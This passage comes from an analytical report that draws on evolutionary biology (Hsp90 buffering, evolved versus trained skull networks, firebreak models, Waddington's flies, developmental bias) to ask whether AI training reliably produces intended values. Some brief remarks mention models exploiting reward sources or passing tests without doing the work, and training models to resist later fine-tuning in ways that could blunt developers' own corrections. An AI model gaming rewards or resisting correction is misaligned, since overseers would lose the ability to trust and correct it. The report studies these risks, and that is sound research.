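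Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90*, tested this explanation in yeast. They used 94 lines from an earlier experiment, all descended from a single ancestor. Researchers in that experiment had restarted each line 100 times from one randomly chosen colony, so even slow-growing mutants survived and selection hardly filtered the mutations. Over roughly 2,000 generations, each line had gathered an average of about four single-letter changes to its DNA, along with other mutations in repetitive stretches. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues blocked Hsp90 with a drug and measured the cells' shapes, which they summarized as 29 composite traits.

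Blocking Hsp90 significantly reduced the differences between the lines in seven of the 29 traits and significantly increased them in none. If Hsp90 buffered new mutations, the differences should have grown. But in four collections of yeast that selection had filtered, including strains from soil and breweries, blocking Hsp90 tended to increase the differences, as it had in Rutherford and Lindquist's flies. To check that the first result was not peculiar to one ancestor, the team also tested 78 offspring of a cross between two very different strains. Selection had never filtered the offspring's combinations of genes, and blocking Hsp90 tended to make the offspring more alike too.

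In all the collections, Hsp90 mainly changed how the strains ranked on a trait and had a comparatively small effect on how widely they varied. The study does not rule out buffering in other organisms or traits, since the shape of yeast cells is very different from the anatomy of a fly. Sato also reports that bacteria with extra supplies of related folding proteins tolerated more mutations. Some biologists still regard Hsp90 as a store of hidden variation, as in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*. Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues agree that such hidden variation is common in nature, but attribute it to selection among mutations.

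The yeast result makes it harder to infer buffering from survivors, and the same problem applies to AI. If a company tries many recipes and releases only the models that pass its tests, the released models will look reliable on those tests. Finding out whether a recipe is robust requires counting the discarded failures or running the recipe again with new disturbances.

### How much of the objection survives

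If much of the robustness of embryos is intrinsic, complex development can become reliable without long selection for buffering. Enzyme chains and simulated gene networks can become robust while selection favours something other than robustness. A supporter of the analogy can then argue that reliability has a more general cause than selection for buffering.

But in each of these cases, selection still removed failures over many generations. Cells with low output left fewer descendants, and networks that did not settle into a stable state left none. A narrower objection therefore still holds. Embryos are robust partly because selection repeatedly tested whole developmental programs and kept the ones that worked. For AI values, the equivalent would be a process that tests whole training recipes and discards the ones that produce bad values.

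Siegal and Bergman's networks were not selected for a particular pattern, and they became robust around whatever pattern they settled into. If AI training produced robustness in the same way, it might reliably produce some set of values, but those need not be the values developers intend.

### Evolved and trained networks that draw the same skull

If the history of a network affects how it works, two networks with the same behaviour but different histories should differ inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared such a pair in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. Each picture was the output of a small neural network that computed a pixel's colour from its position. A visitor picked one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and the program altered the parents' networks to create the next set. The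 networks began small and gained units and connections over the generations.

One of these lineages produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it calculated. They then took a second network with the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to match the skull's colours pixel by pixel. The two networks' pictures look the same.

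Because each network produces only one picture, Kumar and colleagues could map the activity of every internal unit across it. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through the later ones, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only in the final layer. The earlier layers compute the two sides separately through a patchwork of patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull.

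Kumar and colleagues then changed the weights one at a time. Changing a single weight in the evolved network often had an orderly effect, such as making the mouth taller or closing one eye, and the picture remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. The paper's illustrations show each network at its best, but Kumar and colleagues describe them as broadly representative and published the full set. They saw the same contrast when they changed many weights together in random directions, and when they repeated the comparison with two other Picbreeder images.

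The paper calls the trained network's organization "fractured" because it splits one idea, such as symmetry, into separate pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. The two networks are equally accurate with their original weights, but the evolved skull network is better buffered against changes to those weights.

The robust network is the one with a long evolutionary history, which fits the objection. But Picbreeder's visitors picked pictures that interested them. They weren't trying to breed robust networks and had no reason to look at the weights. Their choices may still have favoured robustness, because every new picture came from an altered copy of an earlier network. If most of a network's altered copies produced shapeless blobs, visitors had little reason to keep breeding from it. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Picbreeder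 networks came to withstand harmful mutations and to vary in ways that people found useful. If this explanation is right, selection on outputs can improve a network's internal organization, provided the outputs regularly include those of altered copies.

Kumar and colleagues describe Picbreeder as a toy domain and do not present it as a better way to train AI. They also don't claim that gradient descent always produces a fractured network, and suspect that the single fixed objective may matter more than gradient descent itself. In an earlier experiment, Kenneth Stanley, a coauthor, and a colleague used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular images, with no human choosing along the way. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals, which hints at the same disorder. Evolution toward a fixed target may therefore be no better than gradient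 descent toward one.

The order of learning may also have mattered. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry came first, then something like a face, and only later the skull. The trained network had to match the whole skull from the start. Kumar and colleagues suggest that language models may face a similar problem, because they encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas people normally learn to add first. The models may therefore learn separate, makeshift kinds of arithmetic for each.

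Kumar and colleagues use GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, as their language model example. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered ten each time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but they point out that it may have learned either a single method of addition or enough separate methods to cover the familiar cases.

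Values could have the same problem. A model might have one set of habits that keeps it honest about medicine and another that keeps it honest in negotiations. It would pass tests of both, but further training might change one without changing the other. The skull experiment illustrates this possibility but is not evidence for it. It also involved changing the weights of a finished network, which is more like later fine-tuning than like a bad batch of data during training. To test canalization in training itself, researchers would have to disturb the training process and see whether the network still learned to draw the skull.

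### Laboratories as selectors of training recipes

A defender of the analogy can reply that AI training also has an evolutionary history. Laboratories try out network designs, data mixtures and reward schemes, keep what works and build the next generation of models on it. The unit of selection is then the training recipe, which corresponds to the genome. The recipes behind today's leading models are the product of a great deal of trial and error.

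Training recipes go through few rounds of selection by biological standards. The line from GPT-2 to GPT-4 has only three generations, although laboratories test many more recipes on smaller models in between. Siegal and Bergman's study simulated the development of about 200,000 animals, 500 in each of 400 generations. At the estimated $2.75 million for Olmo 3's larger model, 200,000 training runs would cost $550 billion.

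This comparison is a little unfair to the laboratories, because mutations are random, whereas engineers usually change a recipe for a reason, copy good ideas from competitors and undo changes that fail. Sensitivity in Siegal and Bergman's simulation also fell sharply within a few generations, so a short history does not rule out buffering. The bigger difference is the number of individuals in each generation. Natural selection acts on a developmental program through many embryos, each with its own accidents, while a laboratory may train its largest model only once.

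With one run per recipe, a laboratory cannot distinguish a reliable recipe from a lucky one. Suppose recipe A produces a model that scores 90 on a test of honesty every time. Recipe B produces a model that scores 95 half the time and 70 the other half, an average of 82.5. If the laboratory trains one model with each, B has a 50% chance of looking better. If it trains four with each and keeps the best single model, B wins unless all four of its runs go badly:

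$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^4=\tfrac{15}{16}\approx 94\%$$

Stabilizing selection would favour recipe A, because it penalizes variation around the best value, whereas choosing the best run favours recipe B. If the test measures honesty accurately, this may not harm the model the laboratory releases. But the laboratory has now adopted a fragile recipe, and the next model it trains with it has an even chance of being much worse.

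What laboratories measure also matters. They discard recipes that make training unstable, much as Siegal and Bergman discarded networks that failed to settle. This alone might make training more robust without favouring any particular values. Laboratories then compare the surviving models on skills such as mathematics and programming, on users' preferences and on safety tests. Only some of these measurements concern values, and they mostly depend on the model's answers and actions.

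Laboratories mostly work to make their models more capable, so the best value of many traits keeps moving. Biologists call this kind of selection directional, and de Visser and colleagues explain that it is a poor way to build buffering for its own sake. While a trait is still improving, a gene that dampens all changes also dampens the useful ones. Buffering is more likely to evolve after the trait has reached its best value and stayed there. Honesty could have a stable best value, since developers may want the same honesty from every generation of models. But the training recipe changes with each generation, and developers may accept slightly less honesty in exchange for a large gain in skill.

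Selecting on behaviour can also miss differences in how models respond to change. A laboratory that scored the two skull networks by their pictures would rate them equally, although one network's picture breaks down when its weights change. It would also give equal ratings to two models that answer honestly for different reasons. Testing altered copies would reveal more. For example, a laboratory could briefly fine-tune each candidate on unrelated tasks and prefer the one whose values changed least.

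Safeguards around a model can also hide its weaknesses. Frank gives the example of data storage, where engineers learned to spread copies of data across many disks. A single failure then mattered less, so they began to buy cheaper disks that failed more often. Similarly, if a company placed a filter between a model and its users and judged training recipes only by what passed through the filter, it would have less reason to reject a recipe that produced worse values. It might notice the decline only when the filter failed.

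None of these limits is permanent. Natural selection is inefficient at building genetic buffering largely because mutations are rare, but developers can make disturbances as common as they like. They could compare training recipes by training hundreds of small models with different seeds, mislabelled examples and altered data mixtures, then keep the recipe whose models stayed closest to the intended values on average. This would select directly for buffering, around values the developers had chosen. It would work only if their tests measured values accurately and a recipe that was robust in small models stayed robust in large ones.

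## A stable range of disturbances

The second objection is that the disturbances embryos face have stayed much the same, while those that AI models face change with each generation of models. Natural selection can favour protection only against disturbances that a lineage meets, such as a hot summer or an unusually small egg. A laboratory that wants to select for buffering has to decide which disturbances to test.

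### Highly optimized tolerance

Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, explain why a system can be robust and fragile at the same time. The name refers to systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite the hazards they usually face. Carlson and Doyle illustrate the idea with a forest on a square grid, where each square either holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every other tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after one spark:

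$$Y=\rho-\langle f\rangle$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of squares planted and $\langle f\rangle$ is the average share burnt. A forest that covers 80% of the grid and loses an average of 5% of the grid to fire has a yield of 75%.

If trees are planted at random, planting more raises the yield only until most of them connect. After that, one spark can burn almost everything. A planner who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty squares as firebreaks, close together where sparks are common and far apart where they are rare. On a grid of 32 by 32 squares, a program that added trees one at a time, always in the most useful place, reached yields above 90%.

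The planned forest does badly if sparks start landing where there are few firebreaks, and a single tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through. The random forest has neither weakness, because the sizes of its fires do not depend on where sparks tend to land, and a few extra trees make little difference.

Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, analyse a simpler version without a map. Each kind of disturbance $i$ has a probability $p_i$, and the designer divides a fixed amount of protection among them. Suppose there are two kinds, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the total protection is 1, and the loss from each kind is 1 divided by its protection $r_i$. The expected loss is then

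$$\frac{0.9}{r_1}+\frac{0.1}{r_2}$$

At the best split, moving a little protection from one kind of disturbance to the other does not reduce the expected loss. This requires $0.9/r_1^2=0.1/r_2^2$, so $r_1$ is three times $r_2$. The common disturbance gets 0.75 of the protection and the rare one gets 0.25. The expected loss is 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6, compared with 2 for an even split. If the probabilities swap, the tuned system's expected loss rises to about 0.13 + 3.6 = 3.73, while the even split's stays at 2.

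| Protection | Expected loss, original probabilities | Expected loss, swapped probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Even: 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A swap is an extreme change, and the tuned system copes with smaller ones. It does better than the even split as long as the first disturbance accounts for more than 75% of cases. Even if a complete swap is possible, tuning gives a lower average loss when the chance of a swap is below about 19%. The objection therefore holds only if the changes in AI training are large, or fairly likely to involve disturbances against which a model has little protection.

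Natural selection can produce such systems without a planner. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated 1,000 small forests that reproduced, mutated and competed. For half of the starting population, called tortoises, fitness was a forest's average yield over every possible spark. For the other half, called hares, fitness was the yield after one randomly chosen spark per generation. Over time the hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks rarely landed, which left room for more trees. The hares outcompeted the tortoises for long periods, until a spark hit that corner and killed nearly all the hares. They recovered only because the simulation always preserved the 50 best forests of each type.

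Selection tunes real lineages to the disturbances they have met, not to every disturbance that could happen. A system can also become tuned within a single lifetime. Stromberg and Carlson modelled an immune system that adapts to past infections, and found the same combination of robustness and fragility. An AI might likewise become tuned to the conditions of a single training run.

Carlson and Doyle stress that their forest is not a realistic model of any particular system. It also implies less about intrinsic robustness, which comes from how a system is built, than about robustness that comes from tuning. The random forest, which has no tuning, is the extreme case. Changing where sparks land makes no difference to it, but it burns easily. If part of an embryo's reliability is intrinsic, as the simulated gene networks suggest, that part need not fail when the disturbances change.

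### Heat, ether and hidden variation

Experimenters can test whether buffering has a limited range by exposing embryos to something their ancestors rarely met. Waddington did this with ether and heat. *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals* describes how ether vapour caused some fruit fly embryos to grow enlarged halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings, making the flies look as if they had a second pair of wings. Waddington bred from the affected flies, and within 30 generations some of their descendants had wing-like halteres without exposure to ether.

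In the heat experiment, Waddington bred one line only from flies whose wing veins the heat had disrupted. The share of heated flies with the defect rose from 34% to more than 96% by generation 18. Waddington also raised some flies from each generation without heat. None had the defect until generation 14, when a few did. By breeding from such flies, Waddington obtained lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had the defect at a normal temperature.

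A second line of flies is even more relevant to the objection. Waddington bred this line only from flies whose wings stayed normal after the heat. The share with the defect fell from 34% in generation 5, when Waddington settled on the most effective timing for the heat, to about 7% in generation 16. It later rose again, and Waddington could not explain why. For a while, at least, a lineage repeatedly exposed to a once unusual disturbance became better buffered against it.

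Waddington concluded that the original flies already carried genetic variants that favoured the defect, but that their combined effect stayed below a threshold at normal temperatures. Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*. They heated pupae from four inbred populations and a mixture of all four, then bred from flies that grew extra wing veins. Extra veins began to appear without heat in the mixture and in one inbred population. Another inbred population, with about a quarter as much genetic variation, never produced them without heat, and the remaining two died out after three generations of heating. Most of the variants responsible had been present at the start. The website Genes to Genomes describes a 2017 repeat of Waddington's experiment in which new mutations also played a part,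 but Sabarís and colleagues found no sign that mutations caused by heat had driven the change in their flies.

Sabarís and colleagues also bred for extra veins without heat, and this worked too, so some of the variation was visible under normal conditions. In the mixed population, breeding with and without heat favoured partly different variants, so heat did more than reveal a fixed set of hidden variants.

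These experiments are good evidence that a fly's normal wings depend on fairly normal conditions, but weaker evidence that selection tuned the buffering to those conditions. A variant may have no visible effect because it is too weak to cross a threshold, and selection may have removed the variants that were easy to see, as it seems to have done in the yeast experiments on Hsp90. *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness to, New Mutations* cautions that, despite a long history of such experiments, nobody had shown that any specific gene product adds robustness to naturally occurring mutations.

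AI models can also differ in ways that familiar tests rarely reveal, like those that Yang and Park pretrained with different seeds.

### How stable natural conditions are

*Parallel trait adaptation across opposing thermal environments in experimental Drosophila melanogaster populations* describes varied environments as the norm in nature. Fly embryos cope with much of this variation. *Temporal development of Drosophila embryos is highly robust across a wide temperature range* reports that development time differs by only a few per cent among embryos kept at the same temperature. This held for three species at many temperatures, and the timing was most uniform between 19 and 23°C.

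The range of conditions therefore stayed stable. Embryos experience cold and warm days, as their ancestors did, but few spend four hours at 40°C. Whole species also have limited ranges. Zhou and colleagues point out that microbes live at almost every temperature at which water is liquid, but no single microbe tolerates nearly all of them.

A supporter of the analogy could reply that varied conditions select for broad buffering, so a lineage with a varied past would also be ready for new disturbances. Zhou and colleagues saw something like this in a variant of their simulation. Forests that evolved in a habitat where sparks landed evenly had firebreaks everywhere and almost never suffered large losses. After moving to a habitat with uneven sparks, however, these generalists did worse than the local specialists until a rare spark wiped the specialists out. The generalists then evolved into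 specialists themselves.

Experiments on living organisms are less encouraging. In *Adaptation to fluctuations in temperature by nine species of bacteria*, Saarinen, Laakso and colleagues (2018) kept some populations at a constant 30°C and moved others between 20, 30 and 40°C every two hours. After 79 days, bacteria from the changing environment generally produced more biomass than the others when the temperature fluctuated. They did no better at a steady 20, 30 or 40°C, and at 30°C they grew more slowly. They had adapted to the fluctuation without becoming more tolerant of the temperatures it included. However, each species started from a single colony and had only about 86 generations to evolve, so broader tolerance might have appeared later.

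Organisms can also cope with variation by changing, which biologists call plasticity. In *Plasticity predicts evolution in a marine alga*, 400 generations in a fluctuating environment made 11 of 16 lineages more plastic. Plasticity can keep an organism healthy while altering the trait an observer measures. A good AI would need to adapt its behaviour to each situation while the values that guide it stay the same.

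Variation in the environment may affect robustness to mutations as well. In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated gene networks evolving to draw a target pattern, and periodically switched the target between two patterns. Across 105 pairs of patterns, this generally made the networks more robust to mutation than networks with one fixed target. By contrast, in *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms and eukaryotic cells*, Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023) found that constant environments favoured high robustness to mutation and a change of environment favoured lower robustness. The results may differ because Petak and colleagues' networks kept returning to the same two related targets, whereas Jiang and colleagues' populations had to reach a new one. Neither study measured how well a robust population withstood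 an unfamiliar disturbance, which is the evidence the reply needs.

### What changes between AI models

Several of the conditions that could affect a model's values differ from one generation of models to the next:

- Data: early language models learned mainly from text that people had written, while newer ones also learn from text that other models produced.
- Scale: GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, and a larger network may learn solutions that a smaller one couldn't.
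- Reward sources: early assistants such as InstructGPT learned from people's judgments, while newer models also learn from other models' judgments and from programs that check answers. Each source makes different mistakes that a model could learn to exploit.
- Tasks: developers once trained assistants mostly to answer single questions, but now train them on long software projects, where a model may find ways to pass a test without doing the work.
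- Autonomy: a chatbot waits for a person's next message, whereas an agent can take many actions before anyone checks them.

Other conditions have hardly changed. Developers still use gradient descent, start from random weights and pretrain on large amounts of human writing. Every training run has a seed, and every large dataset contains errors. The objection is weak for these disturbances because they recur in each generation. A recipe that handles them now will probably also handle them in the next model.

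The disanalogy is stronger for scale and autonomy because they mostly change in one direction. A warm spring may follow a cold one, so a lineage that has survived both has some experience of the conditions it may face next year. But a laboratory's next model may be larger and more autonomous than any of its predecessors, which would put it outside the range of past experience. Several conditions also tend to change at once, so if a new model is less honest, its developers may not know whether the data, the rewards or the longer tasks caused the change.

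An embryo's development ends in a body that keeps roughly the same form, but a company can fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose at any time, even after deployment. The model's values would then have to survive a disturbance that comes after the original training.

### Training a model to resist later changes

Developers can train directly for this kind of persistence. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes the copy on some other task. It then tests whether the copy still shows the behaviour that the developers want to keep. If the behaviour has weakened, the program adjusts the original model so that the next copy will lose less of it, and repeats the process with other tasks. The aim is to make a quantity like this as small as possible:

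$$J(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\sum_k p_k\,B\big(F_k(\theta)\big)$$

$L(\theta)$ is the ordinary training loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $F_k(\theta)$ is the set of weights after fine-tuning of kind $k$. $B$ measures how badly the fine-tuned copy fails the behaviour test, $p_k$ is how often the program trains against that kind of fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of persistence relative to everything else.

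Suppose a model gives honest answers 95% of the time, but only 70% of the time after fine-tuning on sales conversations. Training against that disturbance might raise the 70% to 90%. This would buffer the model around a target that the developers had chosen.

The probabilities $p_k$ correspond to the planner's map of where sparks land, so the method has the weakness that Carlson and Doyle describe. It gives no direct protection against kinds of fine-tuning that the developers left off their list. The list is hard to complete, partly because fine-tuning on a narrow task can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. Practice runs also have to be fairly short because the program repeats them many times, whereas a company may later fine-tune the model for much longer.

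A fair test would therefore use conditions not used in training, such as new data, longer fine-tuning, different settings and several seeds. The worst result matters as well as the average, because someone who wants to remove a safeguard will look for whatever the developers protected least. In the worked example, a person who always chose the second disturbance would cause a loss of 4 on the tuned system but only 2 on the even split.

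A model may also keep passing the behaviour test without keeping the underlying value. For example, it could still refuse a familiar set of requests while its conduct changed elsewhere. If training makes the model resist too many kinds of change, the developers' own later corrections may have little effect too.

### Widening the range deliberately

Developers can make familiar disturbances common and, unlike evolution, can also prepare for a disturbance before it happens. They can judge a recipe by its performance over a whole set of possible events, as Zhou and colleagues judged the tortoises, whereas natural selection relies only on the events that occur.

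In the worked example, this foresight requires fairly little extra protection. With 25% more protection split evenly, each disturbance gets 0.625, so the loss is 1.6 whichever one is common. This equals the tuned system's best result. Carlson and Doyle likewise note that engineers often accept slightly less than the maximum yield in return for robustness to flaws and unexpected events.

The protection needed to limit the loss grows with the number of separate disturbances. If developers divide a total protection of 1 evenly among ten kinds, each gets 0.1 and the loss is 10, whatever the probabilities. Bringing the loss back down to 2 would take five times as much protection. Protection may also reduce performance. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximize robustness and performance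 at the same time. AI models are not linear, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that such a tradeoff need not come from poor design.

Competition could discourage laboratories from testing models under unlikely conditions. The hares usually beat the tortoises because they didn't use space for protection against rare sparks. A laboratory that skips these tests may similarly release a more capable model sooner, and nothing may go wrong for years.

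The ten-way calculation assumes that protection against one disturbance does nothing for the others. If a single mechanism protects against many of them, broad buffering could be much easier to achieve. Petak and colleagues' paired patterns came from a shared rule, and in some cases the networks evolved to produce either pattern when given the right starting signal. A model that had learned a general reason to be honest might similarly stay honest in sales, medicine and software projects, including in situations its developers never simulated. If it had learned a separate habit for each setting, every new use would need its own protection. Developers could check for shared protection by training against some kinds of disturbance and measuring whether the model also becomes more robust to kinds left out of training.

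## Targets selected for being reachable

The third objection is that embryos are a biased sample. Biologists can observe only the body forms that development produced reliably enough for a lineage to survive. Developers choose a model's intended values for other reasons, such as what they believe is right or what customers will accept, so training may not be able to produce those values.

Suppose there are 1,000 conceivable forms. Development succeeds 95% of the time for 10 of them and 1% of the time for the other 990. If each pair of parents has 20 embryos, a reliable form leaves 19 healthy offspring per pair, while an unreliable one leaves an average of 0.2. A population of 1,000 animals with an unreliable form would shrink to about 100 in one generation, 10 in the next and 1 in the one after that. Later observers would find only the 10 reliable forms and would see development succeed 95%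 of the time. The average over all the conceivable forms is much lower:

$$\frac{10\times0.95+990\times0.01}{1000}\approx0.019$$

Someone who picked a form at random could therefore expect success about 1.9% of the time. Developers don't pick their targets at random, so their prospects may be much better than that. If $q$ is the chance that the chosen target is one of the reachable ones, the expected rate of success is

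$$S=0.95q+0.01(1-q)$$

which is 48% when $q$ is 0.5 and about 86% when $q$ is 0.9. Embryos reveal almost nothing about $q$. An observer would see the same 95% whether 10 of the 1,000 forms were reachable or 900 were.

This objection doesn't require natural selection to have made any embryo better buffered. Selection could have left every developmental process unchanged and only removed the forms that were hard to produce.

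### Forms that development favours

Biologists have long argued about how strongly development limits the forms available to natural selection. *The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024) quotes a standard definition from a 1985 paper by John Maynard Smith and others. By that definition, a developmental constraint exists when the way an organism develops makes some variants more likely to arise than others, or limits how much the organism can vary at all. *Bias and Evolution of the Mutationally Accessible Phenotypic Space* separates the two halves of that definition, using "constraint" for forms that mutations cannot produce and "bias" for forms that they are less likely to produce.

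Pere Alberch, a biologist who helped write the 1985 definition, looked for constraints in malformed animals. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally occur, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Among malformed mammals, a single central eye is fairly common but three eyes are not. Alberch assumed that such animals die without offspring, so selection could not have refined two-headedness step by step. If so, the pattern must come from how embryos build heads.

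Cao and colleagues point out a weakness in this reasoning. People record only the malformed animals that live long enough to be noticed, so Alberch's evidence has a selection effect. A three-headed embryo might occasionally arise and die while still tiny. Malformed embryos also inherit their developmental machinery from ancestors that survived selection, so past selection influences the malformations they can produce.

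Experiments on feet avoid some of these problems. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch's ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) describes how Alberch and Emily Gale treated the growing limbs of frogs and salamanders with a drug that stops cells from dividing. With fewer cells to build from, the frogs tended to lose the first toe and the salamanders the last ones, which in each group are the toes that form latest. Frog and salamander species have repeatedly lost the same toes during evolution. Other biologists have since argued that evolution removes toes by destroying ones that had already begun to form, and that five toes are usual because mutations that change the number have harmful side effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that these arguments don't explain why frogs and salamanders lose different toes.

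The best numbers come from RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical unit that folds into a shape. Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021), in *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, generated random chains, predicted how they would fold and compared the results with natural RNA. Counting similar shapes as one, they estimated that chains of 126 units can form about a trillion shapes, but their database of natural RNA contained only 68. Depending on chain length, about a thousand to a million random chains were enough to produce essentially every natural shape. Shapes that were more common among the random chains were also more common in nature, with correlations from 0.86 to 0.95.

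Dingle and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a findability constraint. Many different chains fold into the common shapes, so evolution finds those shapes quickly and rarely or never reaches the others. In the example of the 1,000 forms, unreliable forms arose and died out, whereas most RNA shapes never arose. In both cases, observers see a biased sample. But folding is far simpler than the growth of an embryo, and being easy to find isn't quite the same as forming reliably. The two properties tend to occur together, because a mutation is less likely to change a shape that many similar chains share.

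Some biologists object to the word "bias". *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* discusses Isaac Salazar-Ciudad's view that it makes no sense to imagine a range of possible forms and then be surprised when most do not appear. On this view, nothing distorts development, because development is simply how forms arise. The paper answers that evenly distributed mutations produce an uneven but predictable distribution of forms, with simpler forms more likely.

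Salazar-Ciudad's point undermines the figure of 1.9%. Nobody knows how to count conceivable forms, and a biologist who imagined more of them would get a smaller percentage. But the point doesn't justify the 95% figure, because developers do begin by imagining a target and only afterwards find out whether training can produce it. If training also favours simple outcomes, complex values would be among the harder targets to reach.

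### Where human values come from

Human values seem to support the analogy better than bodies do, because they are the outcome in question and they form in brains that learn. A supporter can point out that nearly every child grows up to have recognizably human values, and ask why a model should not develop them too. The answer depends on whether human values are buffered at all, and on whether they were ever the target of any process.

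Turner argued in 2022 that the genome cannot specify most values directly. Genes can attach a reward to something with a predictable position in the nervous system. The cells that carry signals from the eye are in much the same place in everyone, so an innate circuit could respond to shapes like a baby's face. But each person has to learn a concept such as death or betrayal, and their experience determines which neurons come to represent it. To make fear of death innate, the genome would have to connect fear to neurons that do not yet represent anything.

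The brains of people born blind are organized differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would probably miss it. Blind people still care about others, which suggests that such care doesn't depend on a circuit of this kind. Turner estimated a chance of about 3% that genes have direct access to several concepts like that of a person.

Critics answered that an innate circuit doesn't need to find a finished concept. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns to recognize her in detail. A crude detector is enough to start this process, although a gosling hatched in front of a person may follow the person. Another critic noted that bodies regulated hunger and danger long before complex brains evolved, so genes could build new motives on those older systems. Both replies describe indirect routes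 and are compatible with Turner's main conclusion that the inherited part is fairly simple and the rest is learned.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory of how two parts of the brain connect. As Asterisk magazine describes it, one part, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and issues the rewards that determine what the first part learns. The hardwired part has no concept of a colleague or a joke. Byrnes suggests that learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, connect the two parts by predicting what the hardwired part is about to do.

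Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. An innate circuit triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as when someone tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns to predict this response from whatever else is going on at the time. As the child's understanding grows, more situations trigger laughter, and the response to tickling can develop into an adult sense of humour that includes laughing at a pun or an awkward silence.

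Byrnes expects hundreds or even thousands of these innate signals. Squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive one another, despite having similar learning systems, because different things reward them. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which fits the idea that evolution put much of the brain's detail there. The theory's specifics are still far from validated. If it is right, human values form fairly consistently because people inherit much the same rewards, and a language model inherits none of them.

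Quintin Pope, another AI safety researcher, takes a more hopeful lesson from human learning. Pope thinks training is more like a person learning than like a species evolving, because gradient descent changes a model's weights directly. Pope therefore disputes the common argument that training will miss its target just as evolution selected humans for spreading their genes but produced humans who use contraception. Evolution shaped the brain's rewards and ways of learning, and a person's experiences then shaped their values. Once someone knows a person's rewards, ways of learning and upbringing, evolutionary history adds nothing further to an explanation of that person's values. There are also billions of people to study, while human evolution happened only once. In predicting how an AI's values relate to its training, Pope at first gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about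 4% to evolution, and later moved much of the weight to experiments on neural networks.

Pope adds that evolution could never have made people value genetic fitness for its own sake. No early human had the concept, so none could become attached to it, and selection had no variation in that attachment to act on. Early humans did have concepts of children, friends and food, and they came to value all of these. In this report's terms, genetic fitness was an unreachable target. This suggests that a learner can come to value something only if it can represent it.

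Pope's argument makes human learning a good source of evidence about how values form, but it doesn't show that human learning hits targets. Selection favoured some values fairly directly, such as wanting one's children to survive, and most parents have them. Much else that people care about, from fairness toward strangers to the preservation of old buildings, is just what the process happened to produce. The result looks like a success to people because they judge it by the values the process gave them. A species with quite different values would judge its own result to be a success for the same reason.

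Yudkowsky and Soares stress that human values might have developed very differently. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they imagine aliens that become good at arithmetic before they begin to live in large groups. Such aliens might evolve feelings that track exact degrees of kinship and never develop a general goodwill that can extend to anyone. Cultural accidents also played a part in human values. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Christian belief that God made all people with an important part in ending most slavery, and doubt that humanity's moral progress was inevitable. History happened only once, so nobody can test this. They accept that there must be other routes to universal concern, but would not be shocked if as few as 1% of alien species cared about anyone outside their own species.

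### What people share and where they differ

Yudkowsky and Soares also observe that people's values vary widely. An engineer trying to build a species that reliably pursued one outcome would take this as a bad sign. Whether the variation is large depends on which values one compares and how.

On average, people around the world have very similar value priorities. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used a questionnaire that asks people how important various values are as guiding principles in their lives. It covers ten types of values, including benevolence (caring for people one is close to) and power (status and control over others). They combined results from 13 nations into a single ranking and compared it with results from schoolteachers in 56 nations and students in 54. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. In 83% of the samples, average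 ratings correlated at 0.8 or higher with the worldwide pattern.

But an average can hide a lot of disagreement. If half of a country's people rate tradition at 6 and half rate it at 2, the average is 4, the same as in a country where everyone rates it at 4. Schwartz and Bardi also suggest that some values rank highly everywhere because societies need their members to cooperate. If so, part of the agreement comes from conditions that all human societies share, and a model in training doesn't grow up in a society.

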